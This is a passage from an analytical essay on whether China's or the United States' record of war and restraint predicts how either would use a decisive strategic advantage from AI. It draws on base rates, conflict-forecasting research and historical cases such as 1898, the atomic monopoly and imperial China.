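Prior beliefs also matter more when the record contains no events. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now put China's at 1 in 48, or 2 percent a year. Someone who began by assuming, correctly, that invasions are rare would arrive at a lower rate, but it is hard to say how rare they are for a state like China. IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, calls the most obvious base rate, how often any two countries fight in a given year, "almost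 useless", because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about. *Forecast Factors*, an analysis from the forecasting website Metaculus, counts 19 wars between states since 1990. There are some 18,000 possible pairs of states, so the average risk for a pair is tiny, and it is almost no help in estimating the risk of war between China and Taiwan.

The starting year matters too. The table applies the same 95 percent limit to different versions of China's record through 2025.

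| Count starts in | Invasions | Average per year | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0 in 46 years | 0 | 0.065 |
| 1979 | 1 in 47 years (Vietnam) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1949, narrow count | 2 in 77 years (India, Vietnam) | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 1949, broad count | 4 in 77 years (also Tibet and Korea) | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Starting the count in 1979 instead of 1980 raises the upper limit by half. A count of the era in which Deng Xiaoping replaced Mao's politics with economic reform should start no later than 1979, so that it includes China's invasion of Vietnam. Deng became China's dominant leader in December 1978 and sent the army into Vietnam two months later.

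Starting a state's record just after its last war is biased because it gives any state a record with no wars. In July 1914 an observer could have said that Germany had fought no war in Europe for 43 years. A fair starting point has to be based on something other than the wars, such as the founding of the state or the first year of a dataset.

A real change in China's behavior probably explains why only one of its six inter-state wars on the Correlates of War Project's list came after 1979. But chance could also explain it. If a state fought six wars between 1949 and 2007 at a constant underlying rate, there would be about one chance in seven that at most one of them came after 1979.

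### Counting opportunities instead of years

A year in which a state has nothing to gain from attacking reveals little about how aggressive it is, so the second calculation counts tempting opportunities to attack instead of years. Suppose a cautious state attacks in 5 percent of these opportunities and an aggressive state attacks in 50 percent. An observer tries to tell which kind a state is from the opportunities it passes up.

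| Opportunities, all passed up | Chance if the state is cautious | Chance if it is aggressive | Odds in favor of cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 25 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.001 | about 600 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.000001 | about 376,000 to 1 |

An observer who began with no opinion either way would be 66 percent confident that the state was cautious after it passed up one opportunity, and practically certain after it passed up twenty. Forty-six peaceful years might contain either number of opportunities, so the length of the peace alone does not show whether it is nearly worthless as evidence or nearly conclusive.

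The comparison also makes the method look stronger than it is, because few people think China would attack half the time. If we instead compare a state that attacks in 5 percent of its opportunities with one that attacks in 15 percent, even twenty opportunities without an attack are only about nine times as likely for the first state as for the second.

An attack is stronger evidence about a state's type than a passed-up opportunity. An attack is 10 times as likely to come from the aggressive type (0.5 against 0.05), and it takes four passed-up opportunities to outweigh it. The American record, with its many attacks, is therefore stronger evidence about the United States than an equally long quiet record is about China. But lists of American interventions don't include the occasions when a president could have intervened and chose not to, so the share of its opportunities that the United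 States took is unknown.

Nobody has counted China's opportunities either, and the total would depend on how tempting an opportunity must be to count. Mongolia has about three and a half million people and large mineral deposits, and it has had no Russian garrison since 1992. A generous count would include it for more than thirty years, while a strict one would leave it out because China can buy the minerals and an invasion would alarm Russia. At sea, China has taken some small, low-risk opportunities. By early 1995 it had occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines claims, and in 2012 it gained control of Scarborough Shoal after a standoff with Philippine ships. Neither was an invasion, so neither counts against China's clean record.

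*Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975* (Huth, Bennett and Gelpi 1995) contains some of the data a proper count would need. For rival great powers, including China and the United States, it records the military balance, whether the rival's nuclear weapons could survive a first strike, and whether either side was already involved in another dispute. However, the dataset ends in 1975 and leaves out weak neighbors, which account for most of a strong state's opportunities.

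### Deterrence and selection

Deterrence works by removing opportunities. If an attack would certainly fail, neither a cautious state nor an aggressive one will attack, so restraint doesn't show whether a state is cautious or aggressive, however many years it lasts. China, for example, has not invaded Taiwan since 1949, but for most of that time the People's Liberation Army could not have carried an invasion force across the strait, and in 1996 the United States answered Chinese missile tests by sending two aircraft carrier groups. China's failure to invade is better evidence of its weakness at sea than of its disposition. Likewise, the United States' failure to attack the Soviet Union doesn't show that the United States is peaceful.

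Deterrence is one cause of a selection effect, in which the cases in a dataset differ systematically from those left out. Governments mostly start wars they expect to win. A weak state that expects a strong neighbor to attack may give up a disputed island first, and the neighbor then gets what it wanted without a war. So a state that has fought few wars may want little, may be unable to get what it wants, or may have neighbors that have already given in.

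The political scientist Erik Gartzke (1999) went further in *War Is in the Error Term*, concluding that researchers may become good at anticipating crises but will probably do little better than chance at predicting which crises will become wars. He built on James Fearon's argument that, because war is costly, two governments that could foresee its outcome would both do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. They fail to agree mainly because each is unsure of the other's strength or resolve, and each has a reason to bluff. Gartzke compared this to poker, where the betting would stop if every player always held the same cards and everyone knew it. Governments already account for what both sides can see, such as the size of an army, when they bargain, so whether they fight depends on what they can't see. Researchers can't see those things either, unless they know more than the governments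 did.

On this argument, a state's record of wars partly reflects misjudgments, so a state with many wars may be unusually aggressive or unusually hard for others to judge. Gartzke's reasoning depends on governments weighing the losses from war sensibly, and he treats wars over shifts in power as a rare exception, which not everyone accepts. If he is right, an overwhelming lead in AI that everyone could see would make wars rarer without making the state that held it less aggressive.

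### How well statistical forecasts have done

Political scientists have found dozens of variables that correlate with war, but until fairly recently few checked whether those variables could forecast it. *The perils of policy by p-value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) argued that large studies of conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance on where conflict would break out. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce it. With enough data, a variable that raises the yearly risk of war from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 can easily be significant, but a forecaster who knew about it would still predict peace every time and nearly always be right.

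Ward returned to the problem with another team in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues 2013). They took one of the most cited models of civil war, which James Fearon and David Laitin had built on data up to 1999, and used it to predict the next ten years. Civil wars broke out 33 times in that period. When the team counted only probabilities above 50 percent as warnings, the model correctly predicted two outbreaks and produced no false alarms. With a threshold of 10 percent, it correctly predicted 15 but produced 256 false alarms. Fearon and Laitin meant their model to explain civil wars, not forecast them, so these results don't show that it failed at its purpose. But people who use a war record to choose between two countries are forecasting, so they have to meet the harder standard of predicting accurately.

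Wars between states are rarer than civil wars and harder to predict. In *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?*, Cranmer and Desmarais (2016) tried to forecast which states would start a conflict with which others each year from 1979 to 2001. They compared three kinds of model. The first used only past conflicts, including who had fought whom and who had shared enemies. The second used the standard explanations, such as democracy, trade, relative power, alliances and distance. The third used both.

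The best model used only conflicts from the previous five years. Adding the standard explanations for conflict usually made the forecasts worse. This supports arguing from war records, because recent conflict was a better predictor than whether two states were both democracies. One of the most useful variables was the number of conflicts a state had recently started multiplied by the number its potential target had recently suffered.

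The forecasts were still poor. The best model scored slightly above 0.07 on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1 and random guessing scores well below 0.01. Cranmer and Desmarais read this as predicting about 7 percent of the conflicts that happened, although the score is the share of warnings that were correct, averaged over many possible cut-offs. They cite a 2000 study by Nathaniel Beck, Gary King and Langche Zeng in which a neural network predicted 17 percent of conflicts and the usual method predicted none.

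Much better figures exist, but many come from a measure that also counts correct predictions of peace. Since 1816, pairs of states have had over a million chances to go to war and have done so fewer than a thousand times, so a model that always predicted peace would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. By that measure, Cranmer and Desmarais's own forecasts looked about 90 percent accurate. *Triangulating War* (2018), which trained a model on the years 1816 to 1990 and tested it on the following eleven, also warns about this problem with rare events.

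Their comparison of time spans bears on the argument about 1979. Five years of past conflict predicted much better than one, but ten added little or nothing. These results give little reason to think that a forecaster who knows about the last ten years would learn much more from the thirty-six before them, although a long peace between two states does lower the risk that they will fight. The results also suggest that the American attacks on Iran and Venezuela since June 2025 should count for more in a forecast of the next few years than anything either country did in the 1980s.

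#### Current forecasting systems

The best-known current system is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University. It forecasts deaths from armed conflict every month, up to three years ahead. Much of forecasting consists of projecting recent violence forward. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that used only past patterns of violence and came close to the best version of VIEWS over 36 months, and did better in the first three. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) reports that another such model, HydraNet, beat the 2020 version of VIEWS on the main measure for all three types of violence tested, although VIEWS also used information about politics and geography.

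Recent violence predicts well where fighting will continue, but poorly where it will start or stop. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* describes large gains in predicting continued conflict or peace, but reports that even sophisticated models fail to anticipate tensions rising, spreading or easing. In an example from *The geometry of conflict* (2026), the VIEWS forecast for the border of Kenya and Somalia in early 2023 looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many.

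PRIO reported that VIEWS predicted the most battle deaths in 2026 would occur in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. Most of those places were already at war. Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked in February, was not among the five. A list of the five worst places does not predict peace everywhere else, but it shows that a powerful government's decision to attack a country it was not already fighting is hard for such systems to predict. The argument about AI concerns that kind of decision.

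*Catching the Trigger*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, says that the recent successes of conflict prediction have not extended to wars between states. The last few months before a war may be an exception. *Saving Human Lives* (2014), a review of what the study of complex systems can do for society, reports that a rise in the number of news items about conflict could signal a war between states within the next few months with up to 85 percent confidence. A warning this short is useful to a diplomat in a crisis, but it can't help anyone decide today which country should have a technology years from now.

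### What earlier actions reveal about later ones

Political scientists have also argued for decades about whether governments look at past behavior when they try to predict what other governments will do. Most of this research concerns reputation for resolve, meaning what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war. American presidents have often justified fighting by saying that retreat in one place would invite aggression elsewhere.

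Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press are the best-known scholars to doubt that leaders predict an adversary's behavior from its record of backing down. Mercer argued that leaders attribute an adversary's firmness to its character but its backing down to circumstances, so they don't expect it to back down again. Press studied decisions in the 1930s and the Cold War and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American officials relied on such a record. They considered the opponent's power and its interests in the case at hand. If Press is right, governments facing very high stakes made little use of the kind of evidence that people now offer about China and the United States.

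Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied that Press missed the influence of past behavior by studying only the crises themselves. By the time a crisis begins, leaders' view of an opponent's interests already reflects what they know about its past, so they don't need to mention that past. Argentina's rulers, for example, expected Britain not to fight for the Falkland Islands in 1982 partly because Britain had given way in earlier colonial disputes.

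They then tested the idea on militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. For each pair of states in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other and whether the target had yielded without using force in the past ten years, giving more weight to recent cases. A state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years, even after they controlled for how many disputes each state was usually in. Challenges from states that had not been involved in the earlier dispute rose by about 60 percent. The pattern also held when leaders changed.

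Their results carried over poorly from one kind of issue to another. A state that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge the next year. Backing down over other issues had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect could have been due to chance. If this pattern holds more widely, China's conduct in border disputes is evidence of how it would act in other border disputes, but only weak evidence of whether it would use AI to control foreign governments.

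A critic answered in War on the Rocks, a security website, that states do not behave as a simple theory of reputation expects. In a blog post, *The Credibility Myth Revisited*, the critic adds that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's findings are invalid because they did not measure reputation at all. But the critic accepts that a state's record of past behavior probably influences potential adversaries, and that record is what people appeal to in the argument about AI.

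A larger problem is that this research measures how others treat a state, not whether the state repeats its past behavior. Other governments may wrongly expect a state that yielded once to yield again. Joseph Clare and Vesna Danilovic found that among long-standing rivals, a state that had backed down was more likely to start a later dispute, perhaps to repair its reputation.

Research on rivalry offers more direct evidence that conflict repeats itself. A history of violence between two states is one of the better predictors of further violence between them. Enduring rivals, pairs of states that confront each other repeatedly over many years, have fought more than half of all wars between states since 1816. In the most extreme cases, they are almost eight times as likely to go to war as two states with a single isolated conflict.

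But that finding is about pairs of states. India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly over Kashmir, and their wars are little help in predicting how either would treat Brazil. Applied to China, the research points to danger with Taiwan, India, Japan and the United States, and gives much less reason for concern in Africa or South America. The argument about AI depends on a state having a disposition that affects how it treats every country, including those it has never quarreled with.

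### Beyond the range of the data

All these methods use data from states that faced limits. Every government in the data had to consider that an attack might fail, that the victim's allies might join in, or that its own soldiers and taxpayers might tire of the war. A decisive strategic advantage would remove most of those limits.

Suppose one government attacks whenever it thinks its odds of success are above 60 percent, and another only when it thinks they are above 95 percent. If neither ever sees odds better than 50 percent, neither will have attacked, and no statistical method could tell them apart. If both then see odds of 99 percent, both will attack. If the odds had usually been around 80 percent instead, the first government would have started many wars and the second none, but both would still attack at 99 percent.

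A model fitted to the 80 percent cases would predict that the difference continues, because those cases don't show where the second government's limit lies. More cases of the same kind would not help. Some governments might have no such limit and refuse to attack at any odds, because they want nothing that conquest could bring. Their records would look just like that of the government waiting for better odds.

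Cranmer and Desmarais's forecasts became somewhat less accurate just after the Cold War ended, then recovered in the late 1990s, once the models had trained on several years of conflicts from the new period. A decisive strategic advantage would be a larger change than the end of the Cold War, which left the United States still facing thousands of Russian nuclear weapons. If one state gained power over all the others, the event that most needed predicting might also be the first, when the models would have no data from the new period.

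Past cases in which a state's power grew quickly resemble the situation people worry about more than any average over ordinary years does, but none resembles it closely.

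## How states behaved after their power changed

Comparing a state before and after its power changed separates the effects of power from those of geography, culture and political system better than comparing China with the United States does. If a government used force more often once using force became easier, its earlier restraint was partly due to weakness, and an observer who attributed that restraint to disposition would have been wrong.

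### The United States after the Soviet collapse

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States far stronger than any other state, a condition political scientists call unipolarity. Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, tested whether this changed American behavior. They used Kushi and Toft's data on American threats, displays and uses of force to compare the Cold War years, 1945 to 1990, with the years after 1990. Interventions became significantly more frequent, which they interpret as a structural shift. They add that unipolarity may lead the strongest state into more disputes without making the world more violent overall.

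The number of interventions per year nearly doubled after the Cold War. *Empire by Numbers* (2025), a summary of Toft and Kushi's book on the same data, gives 1 to 1.5 interventions a year before 1945, nearly 2.5 during the Cold War and 4.6 afterwards. The totals in Tufts Now imply lower rates, about 2 a year during the Cold War and 3.8 a year from 1990 to 2019.

Raw intervention rates can mislead because one intervention often leads to another, so a few busy years could look like a lasting change. The no-fly zones that the United States set up over Iraq after the 1991 war led to missile or air strikes in 1993, 1996 and 1998. Kavanagh examined this kind of clustering for the RAND Corporation in *Are U.S. Military Interventions Contagious over Time?*

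Hägerdal and colleagues used a model called ARIMAX that allows for this. A simple version is:

y_t = c + φy_{t−1} + θe_{t−1} + βx_t + δU_t + e_t

Here y_t is the number of interventions in year t, and c is a constant. The term φy_{t−1} carries over part of the previous year's number, and θe_{t−1} carries over part of the previous year's prediction error, the gap between the actual and predicted numbers. The x stands for other influences the researchers want to control for. U is 0 during the Cold War and 1 afterwards, so δ measures the change that the other terms don't explain. The model can also use year-to-year changes instead of levels, so that a long upward drift isn't mistaken for a sudden jump. If φ were 0.5, δ were 1 and θ were 0, the end of the Cold War would add one intervention in the first year, 1.5 in the second and eventually 2 a year, because half of each year's increase would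 carry over to the next.

But U equals 1 in every year after 1990, so the model can't separate the effect of unipolarity from that of any other lasting change that began around then, unless the researchers measured that change and included it in x.

New kinds of conflict are one possible explanation. The early 1990s brought civil wars in Yugoslavia and Somalia, and Soviet vetoes no longer blocked the UN Security Council, so presidents had more requests to intervene and more legal cover. But these opportunities came partly from unipolarity. American aircraft could bomb Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 partly because Russia was too weak to stop them. If power creates opportunities to intervene, a researcher who controls for those opportunities removes some of the effect of power.

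Terrorism is a better alternative explanation, at least for the wars. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro calculated that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. His list consists of the Gulf War, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so 11 of those 13 years must be 2001 to 2011, which leaves two years at war out of the eleven from 1990 to 2000. That is a smaller share than during the Cold War, when Korea and Vietnam took up about 13 years of 44, although new wars began more often in the 1990s. Most of the extra time at war therefore followed the attacks of September 2001. Those attacks explain the invasion of Afghanistan, but they explain the invasion of Iraq much less well, since Iraq had no part in them. It is also hard to imagine an American president invading Iraq in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was Iraq's main arms supplier.

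Better reporting could also create a false increase. The Congressional Research Service keeps a separate list of American uses of force abroad. Countercurrents' *Why US Military Interventions Abroad Increased at a Time When Risks Decreased* (2024) counts 218 cases on it up to 1991 and about 251 from 1991 to 2022, or roughly eight a year. Record-keeping probably explains much of that jump. Since 1973 a law has required presidents to report many deployments to Congress, and one long operation can produce several reports. This problem affects Kushi and Toft's data less because they wrote a documented history of each case. They may still have missed more small deployments from the 1950s than from the 1990s, which matters because much of the increase consists of operations too small to count as wars.

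So the increase is probably real, and unipolarity is probably one of several causes. Toft told Tufts Now that since the Cold War the United States has pursued "fewer and lower national interests" with its interventions. One would expect this if using force had come to require less sacrifice and the government's willingness to make sacrifices had stayed the same.

Monteiro's theory explains whom the strongest state fights. He divides other states into major powers, which have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, and minor powers, which don't. He counts every other nuclear-armed state as a major power. If the strongest state keeps trying to maintain or improve its position, it will come into conflict with minor powers, which nobody can protect. William Wohlforth had argued that unipolarity brings peace because no state can hope to win a contest with the leader.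 The two are partly discussing different wars, since Wohlforth was mainly concerned with rivalry among major powers, and Monteiro agrees that a war between great powers is impossible when there is only one.

Every state the United States has attacked since 1990 lacked nuclear weapons. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would make every other state a minor power in Monteiro's sense, so if the United States or China gained one, it could safely attack the other. Monteiro warns that his theory stops applying once one state can control the external behavior of all the others. Toft and Kushi, writing in Foreign Affairs, define unipolarity by a similarly extreme level of power. They say that a truly unipolar power could defeat all other states combined, and that the United States never could. By their definition, nobody has yet observed the condition that people fear AI could create.

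Toft and Kushi also blame habit. By 1990 the United States had spent four decades backing coups, interfering in elections and running covert operations, and it carried on with greater means. If they are right, China might respond differently to the same increase in power because it lacks that habit, or at least has less of it.

American behavior since 2025 complicates the link with unipolarity. Ullmann (2026) counts strikes on ten countries in the fifteen months to April 2026, when even the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was describing unipolarity as an anomaly. The Loop's *Why regime-change wars return when world order is in transition* argues that powerful states intervene more when the existing order weakens and governments look for new partners, which is nearly the opposite of Monteiro's theory. IP Quarterly's *The Wider View* suggests that three decades of unipolar habits have outlasted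 unipolarity. The two explanations would be hard to tell apart with a few years of evidence, but both suggest that a state that loses its lead does not quickly return to its earlier behavior.

### The United States before and after 1898

In early 1898 the United States had fought no inter-state war for fifty years, according to the Correlates of War Project's list. That was longer than China's 46 years without an invasion. The United States probably had the largest economy in the world, and its army had about 28,000 men.

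Within two years the United States had taken the Philippines, Guam and Puerto Rico from Spain, occupied Cuba, annexed Hawaii and divided Samoa with Germany. In the Philippines it then fought the independence movement that had been its ally against Spain. More than 4,000 Americans and about 20,000 Filipino fighters died, and as many as 200,000 civilians died from violence, hunger and disease. Panickssery imagines an observer in 1895 who is reassured by America's small army, and half a century of evidence would have supported that observer's view.

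Much of the earlier American restraint came from military weakness. In 1873, Spanish authorities in Cuba executed 53 people from the *Virginius*, a ship flying the American flag. The United States settled for compensation, partly because its navy was not fit to fight Spain's. Congress approved the first modern battleships in 1890. In 1898, the new navy destroyed two Spanish squadrons, losing one sailor in the fighting at Santiago and none to enemy fire at Manila.

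In *From Wealth to Power* (1998), Fareed Zakaria listed the occasions between 1865 and 1908 when American leaders could have expanded the country's territory or influence. They passed up most of the early opportunities and took most of the later ones. Zakaria argued that the nation had been rich for decades, but the federal government could not use the wealth because it had few officials and a president who was weak compared with Congress. In 1870, for example, the Senate rejected President Grant's treaty to annex the Dominican Republic. The country expanded once its government grew stronger. Nobody has made a similar count of opportunities for China.

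This case is the strongest historical objection to the claim that China's restraint shows a peaceful disposition. A rich state with modest forces went a long time without a foreign war, then changed suddenly once it had the means. Advocates of a Chinese lead have to explain why China would be different. The case also poses a problem for advocates of an American lead, because the state that changed was a democracy with elections, a free press and a strong legislature.

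The American record before 1898 was not really peaceful, though. The United States took about half of Mexico's territory in 1848, and its army fought Native American nations until 1890. Those nations do not count as states in the Correlates of War data, which therefore barely record the conquest of most of a continent. The United States also often used force overseas on a small scale. The National Interest's *Why is America Addicted to Foreign Interventions?* cites 39 American interventions between 1800 and 1849 from the Congressional Research Service's list. An observer in 1895 who considered all this would have been less surprised by American actions in 1898. A comparable observer of modern China would consider Tibet, the South China Sea and the Indian border as well as the absence of invasions since 1979.

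A state's behavior also depended on its leader. In 1893 American residents of Hawaii overthrew its queen while American marines stood nearby, and the new government asked to join the United States. President Cleveland withdrew the annexation treaty, but President McKinley approved annexation five years later. American power had grown in between, but that hardly explains the difference, because Hawaii could not have resisted in either year. The war with Spain had made the islands more useful as a naval base, and McKinley had fewer objections to empire than Cleveland did.

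American annexations also slowed while American power kept growing. In the 1890s Britain, France, Germany and Japan were all taking colonies, and American expansionists wanted to keep up. After 1945 the United States had close to half of the world's industrial output but took very little territory, and in 1946 it gave the Philippines independence. It could get much of what it wanted through bases, alliances, loans and covert action, and most governments had come to regard colonial conquest as illegitimate.

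### The atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

States usually gain power over decades, but the United States gained a monopoly on the atomic bomb in a single summer. The monopoly lasted until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb too, so they had the classic motive for preventive war, a war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

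A number of people, including some officers, proposed a preventive war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes an April 1948 memorandum in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated one with atomic weapons. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's air force before it could attack was a form of defense. The most official proposal came in December 1947 from the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The board wanted the country to redefine aggression so that American forces could strike before a potential enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider the change and marked the relevant paragraphs for his attention.

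Civilians also argued for preventive war, including Winston Churchill while he was out of office. The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the most disputed case. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* counters that he wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war on certain conditions, to prevent one. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would face the same choice between attacking and threatening to attack.

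Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile distrusts this kind of recollection because Truman was applying later ideas about deterrence to years when American planners were thinking about how to win a war. But the government's conduct is consistent with the memoirs. When Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), argues that Truman took no part in the decision to bomb Japanese cities and was deeply hostile to nuclear weapons from then on. If so, the outcome depended to a worrying degree on who was president.

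#### Why the United States did not attack

The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon, finds most of the usual explanations for why the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet bomb incomplete. American scientists expected the bomb to take longer than it did, but even a ten-year wait would have justified serious thought about stopping it. American conventional forces were weak, but only because the government had let them shrink. Some people said that bombing could not make a country surrender, but Japan had just surrendered after being bombed. The study puts most weight on a moral aversion to starting wars. Americans believed they fought only when attacked, and Pearl Harbor had strengthened that belief.

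The shortage of bombs deserves more weight than the study gives it. In 1993, the secretary of energy released official stockpile figures for the early years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The table shows the Department of Energy (1993) figures beside the higher ones in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
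|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The early bombs were kept in pieces, and about forty men needed two days to assemble one. Truman did not learn how few there were until April 1947. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a secret military study, estimated the effects of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. According to official figures, that was the first year the United States had enough bombs to hit that many. The report concluded that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might strengthen it. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The Office of Net Assessment study argues that the government could have built more bombs if it had wanted to. This is a fair point, although the reactors that made the plutonium had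 serious technical problems.

The moral explanation applies only to starting a war, because the same planners prepared to destroy cities if one began. In Broiler, a war plan approved in 1947, they counted the suffering of Soviet civilians as a bonus. Reluctance to strike first was the main restraint on the Americans, so a Soviet attack on an American ally could have removed it. No such attack came during the American nuclear monopoly. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test ended that monopoly.

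#### What the monopoly achieved

The United States did try to benefit from its nuclear lead. It bought up uranium around the world, but the Soviet Union had its own supplies and those of Czechoslovakia. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all nuclear industry under international control and eventually destroyed the American bombs. The offer was open to suspicion because the United States would have been the only country that already knew how to make a bomb if the agreement collapsed, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The United States never threatened to destroy Soviet cities to force Stalin to accept the plan, although it had used roughly that method to make Japan surrender a year earlier.

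Looser forms of pressure did little. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped in 1945 that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, but found them more stubborn. During the Berlin blockade in 1948 the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but these could not carry atomic bombs, and the blockade lasted until the following May. Communists also took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and were winning the civil war in China. Stalin pretended to be unimpressed by the bomb while ordering his scientists and spies to spare no effort to get one. In April 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, judged that the atomic force could deliver a powerful blow but could not by itself improve the American position in the Cold War.

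This history offers some comfort to people who want the United States to lead in AI. The United States, a democracy, was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and expected to lose that monopoly, but it did not use them to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union. Its restraint continued after the monopoly ended. In 1952, it had 841 bombs, according to the Department of Energy, while the Soviet Union had perhaps fifty, and it was in its second year of fighting Chinese troops in Korea. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe.

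That conclusion also makes the case less reassuring, because restraint by presidents who thought they could not win safely is weak evidence about their disposition. Monteiro does not classify 1945–49 as unipolar, because Soviet superiority on land balanced the American bomb. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AI removes that counterweight by finding and disabling a rival's forces before they can respond. The case shows that a lead of several years in a revolutionary weapon can fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage, and that leaders may not know how far short. No dictatorship has ever had a nuclear monopoly, so the case provides no evidence about how a dictatorship with one would behave.

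### Imperial China

People who expect a powerful China to be peaceful often cite its past. Their best argument is that imperial China was the strongest state in East Asia for centuries and conquered few of its settled neighbors. The political scientist David Kang counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. Korea bordered the far larger Chinese empire but remained a separate kingdom by acknowledging the emperor's superior rank and sending tribute.

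Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming admiral Zheng He led fleets with as many as 27,000 men to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. No European navy of the time could have matched them. The fleets founded no colonies, and the court then stopped sending them. The Portuguese reached India in 1498 with far smaller ships and began building forts there within five years.

Two scholars examined what the same dynasties did on land. Alastair Iain Johnston, whose dispute counts put China second among the major powers, had earlier studied China's classic military texts and Ming strategy towards the Mongols in *Cultural Realism* (1995). He found that the texts often used Confucian language about virtue and winning without fighting, but assumed that conflict was normal and force was effective. Ming officials reasoned from those assumptions, favoring attack when they believed they were strong and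 defense or compromise when they believed they were weak.

In *Harmony and War* (2011), Wang tested three explanations against the history of the Song (960–1279) and Ming (1368–1644) dynasties. The first is that Confucian values made rulers reluctant to fight. The second, Johnston's, is that rulers had learned a culture of hard-headed power politics. The third is that any ruler in their position, whatever their culture, would have attacked when strong and accommodated when weak. Wang concluded that the third fits best.

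The Song dynasty first tried to recover northern land from the Khitan, who ruled a powerful state beyond its frontier. After failed offensives in 979 and 986 and a Khitan invasion in 1004, it agreed to pay them silver and silk every year. The early Ming emperors were stronger and sent armies deep into Mongolia. In 1449 the Mongols destroyed a Ming army and captured the emperor, and the dynasty increasingly relied on the walls now known as the Great Wall. On this evidence, the Great Wall is a sign of military weakness, not of a defensive culture as some people assume.

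The Yongle emperor, who launched Zheng He's voyages, also annexed Vietnam in 1407 and personally led five campaigns into Mongolia. The fleets carried soldiers, and in 1411 they captured a ruler in Sri Lanka and brought him to China. The court ended the voyages while it faced heavy costs and a threat on its northern border, partly because Confucian officials objected to the expense. The decision shows that a strong state can abandon a distant ambition, but not that the Ming had given up force.

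Imperial China's peaceful image comes partly from the Confucian-minded scholars who governed the country and shaped its historical record. Smith notes in his review of *Harmony and War* that they systematically played down war.

Johnston's explanation depends on ideas that Chinese leaders learned, so leaders with other ideas might behave differently. If Wang is right, China would respond to a large gain in power much as other states, including the United States, would. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect Chinese culture to preserve the restraint China showed when it was weaker.

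Their theory has trouble explaining why the Ming left Korea alone when they could have attacked it at many points. A defender could reasonably answer that the Ming had little to gain by fighting because Korea had already submitted. But then the theory can explain both war and peace, unless historians measure strength and submission independently of what the ruler then did. Vietnam also complicates the theory, since the Ming withdrew in 1427 after a costly rebellion and never tried to annex it again.

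The Qing, the dynasty that followed, fit the theory better. Between the 1690s and the 1750s they conquered Mongolia and Xinjiang and took control of Tibet, which roughly doubled the empire. The People's Republic claims most of the land they conquered and has not adopted the view that those conquests were un-Chinese. This weakens the argument that the Qing were an exception to Confucian pacifism because their rulers were Manchus from beyond the Great Wall.

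### Four cases from two countries

In three of these four cases, all but the American nuclear monopoly, the state used force more after it became stronger. This is weak evidence that gaining power leads states to use more force. If gaining power had no effect, and each state were equally likely to use more or less force afterwards, at least three of the four would still use more about 31 percent of the time (5/16).

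Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the cases as independent. Three of them involve the United States, whose leaders in 1990 had inherited bases and habits from 1945 and, to some extent, from 1898. Historians also chose these cases because something dramatic happened or failed to happen. A fair sample would include countries like Canada, which grew rich without starting to attack its neighbors. It would also include West Germany and Japan after 1945, although American protection and memories of defeat make both hard to interpret.

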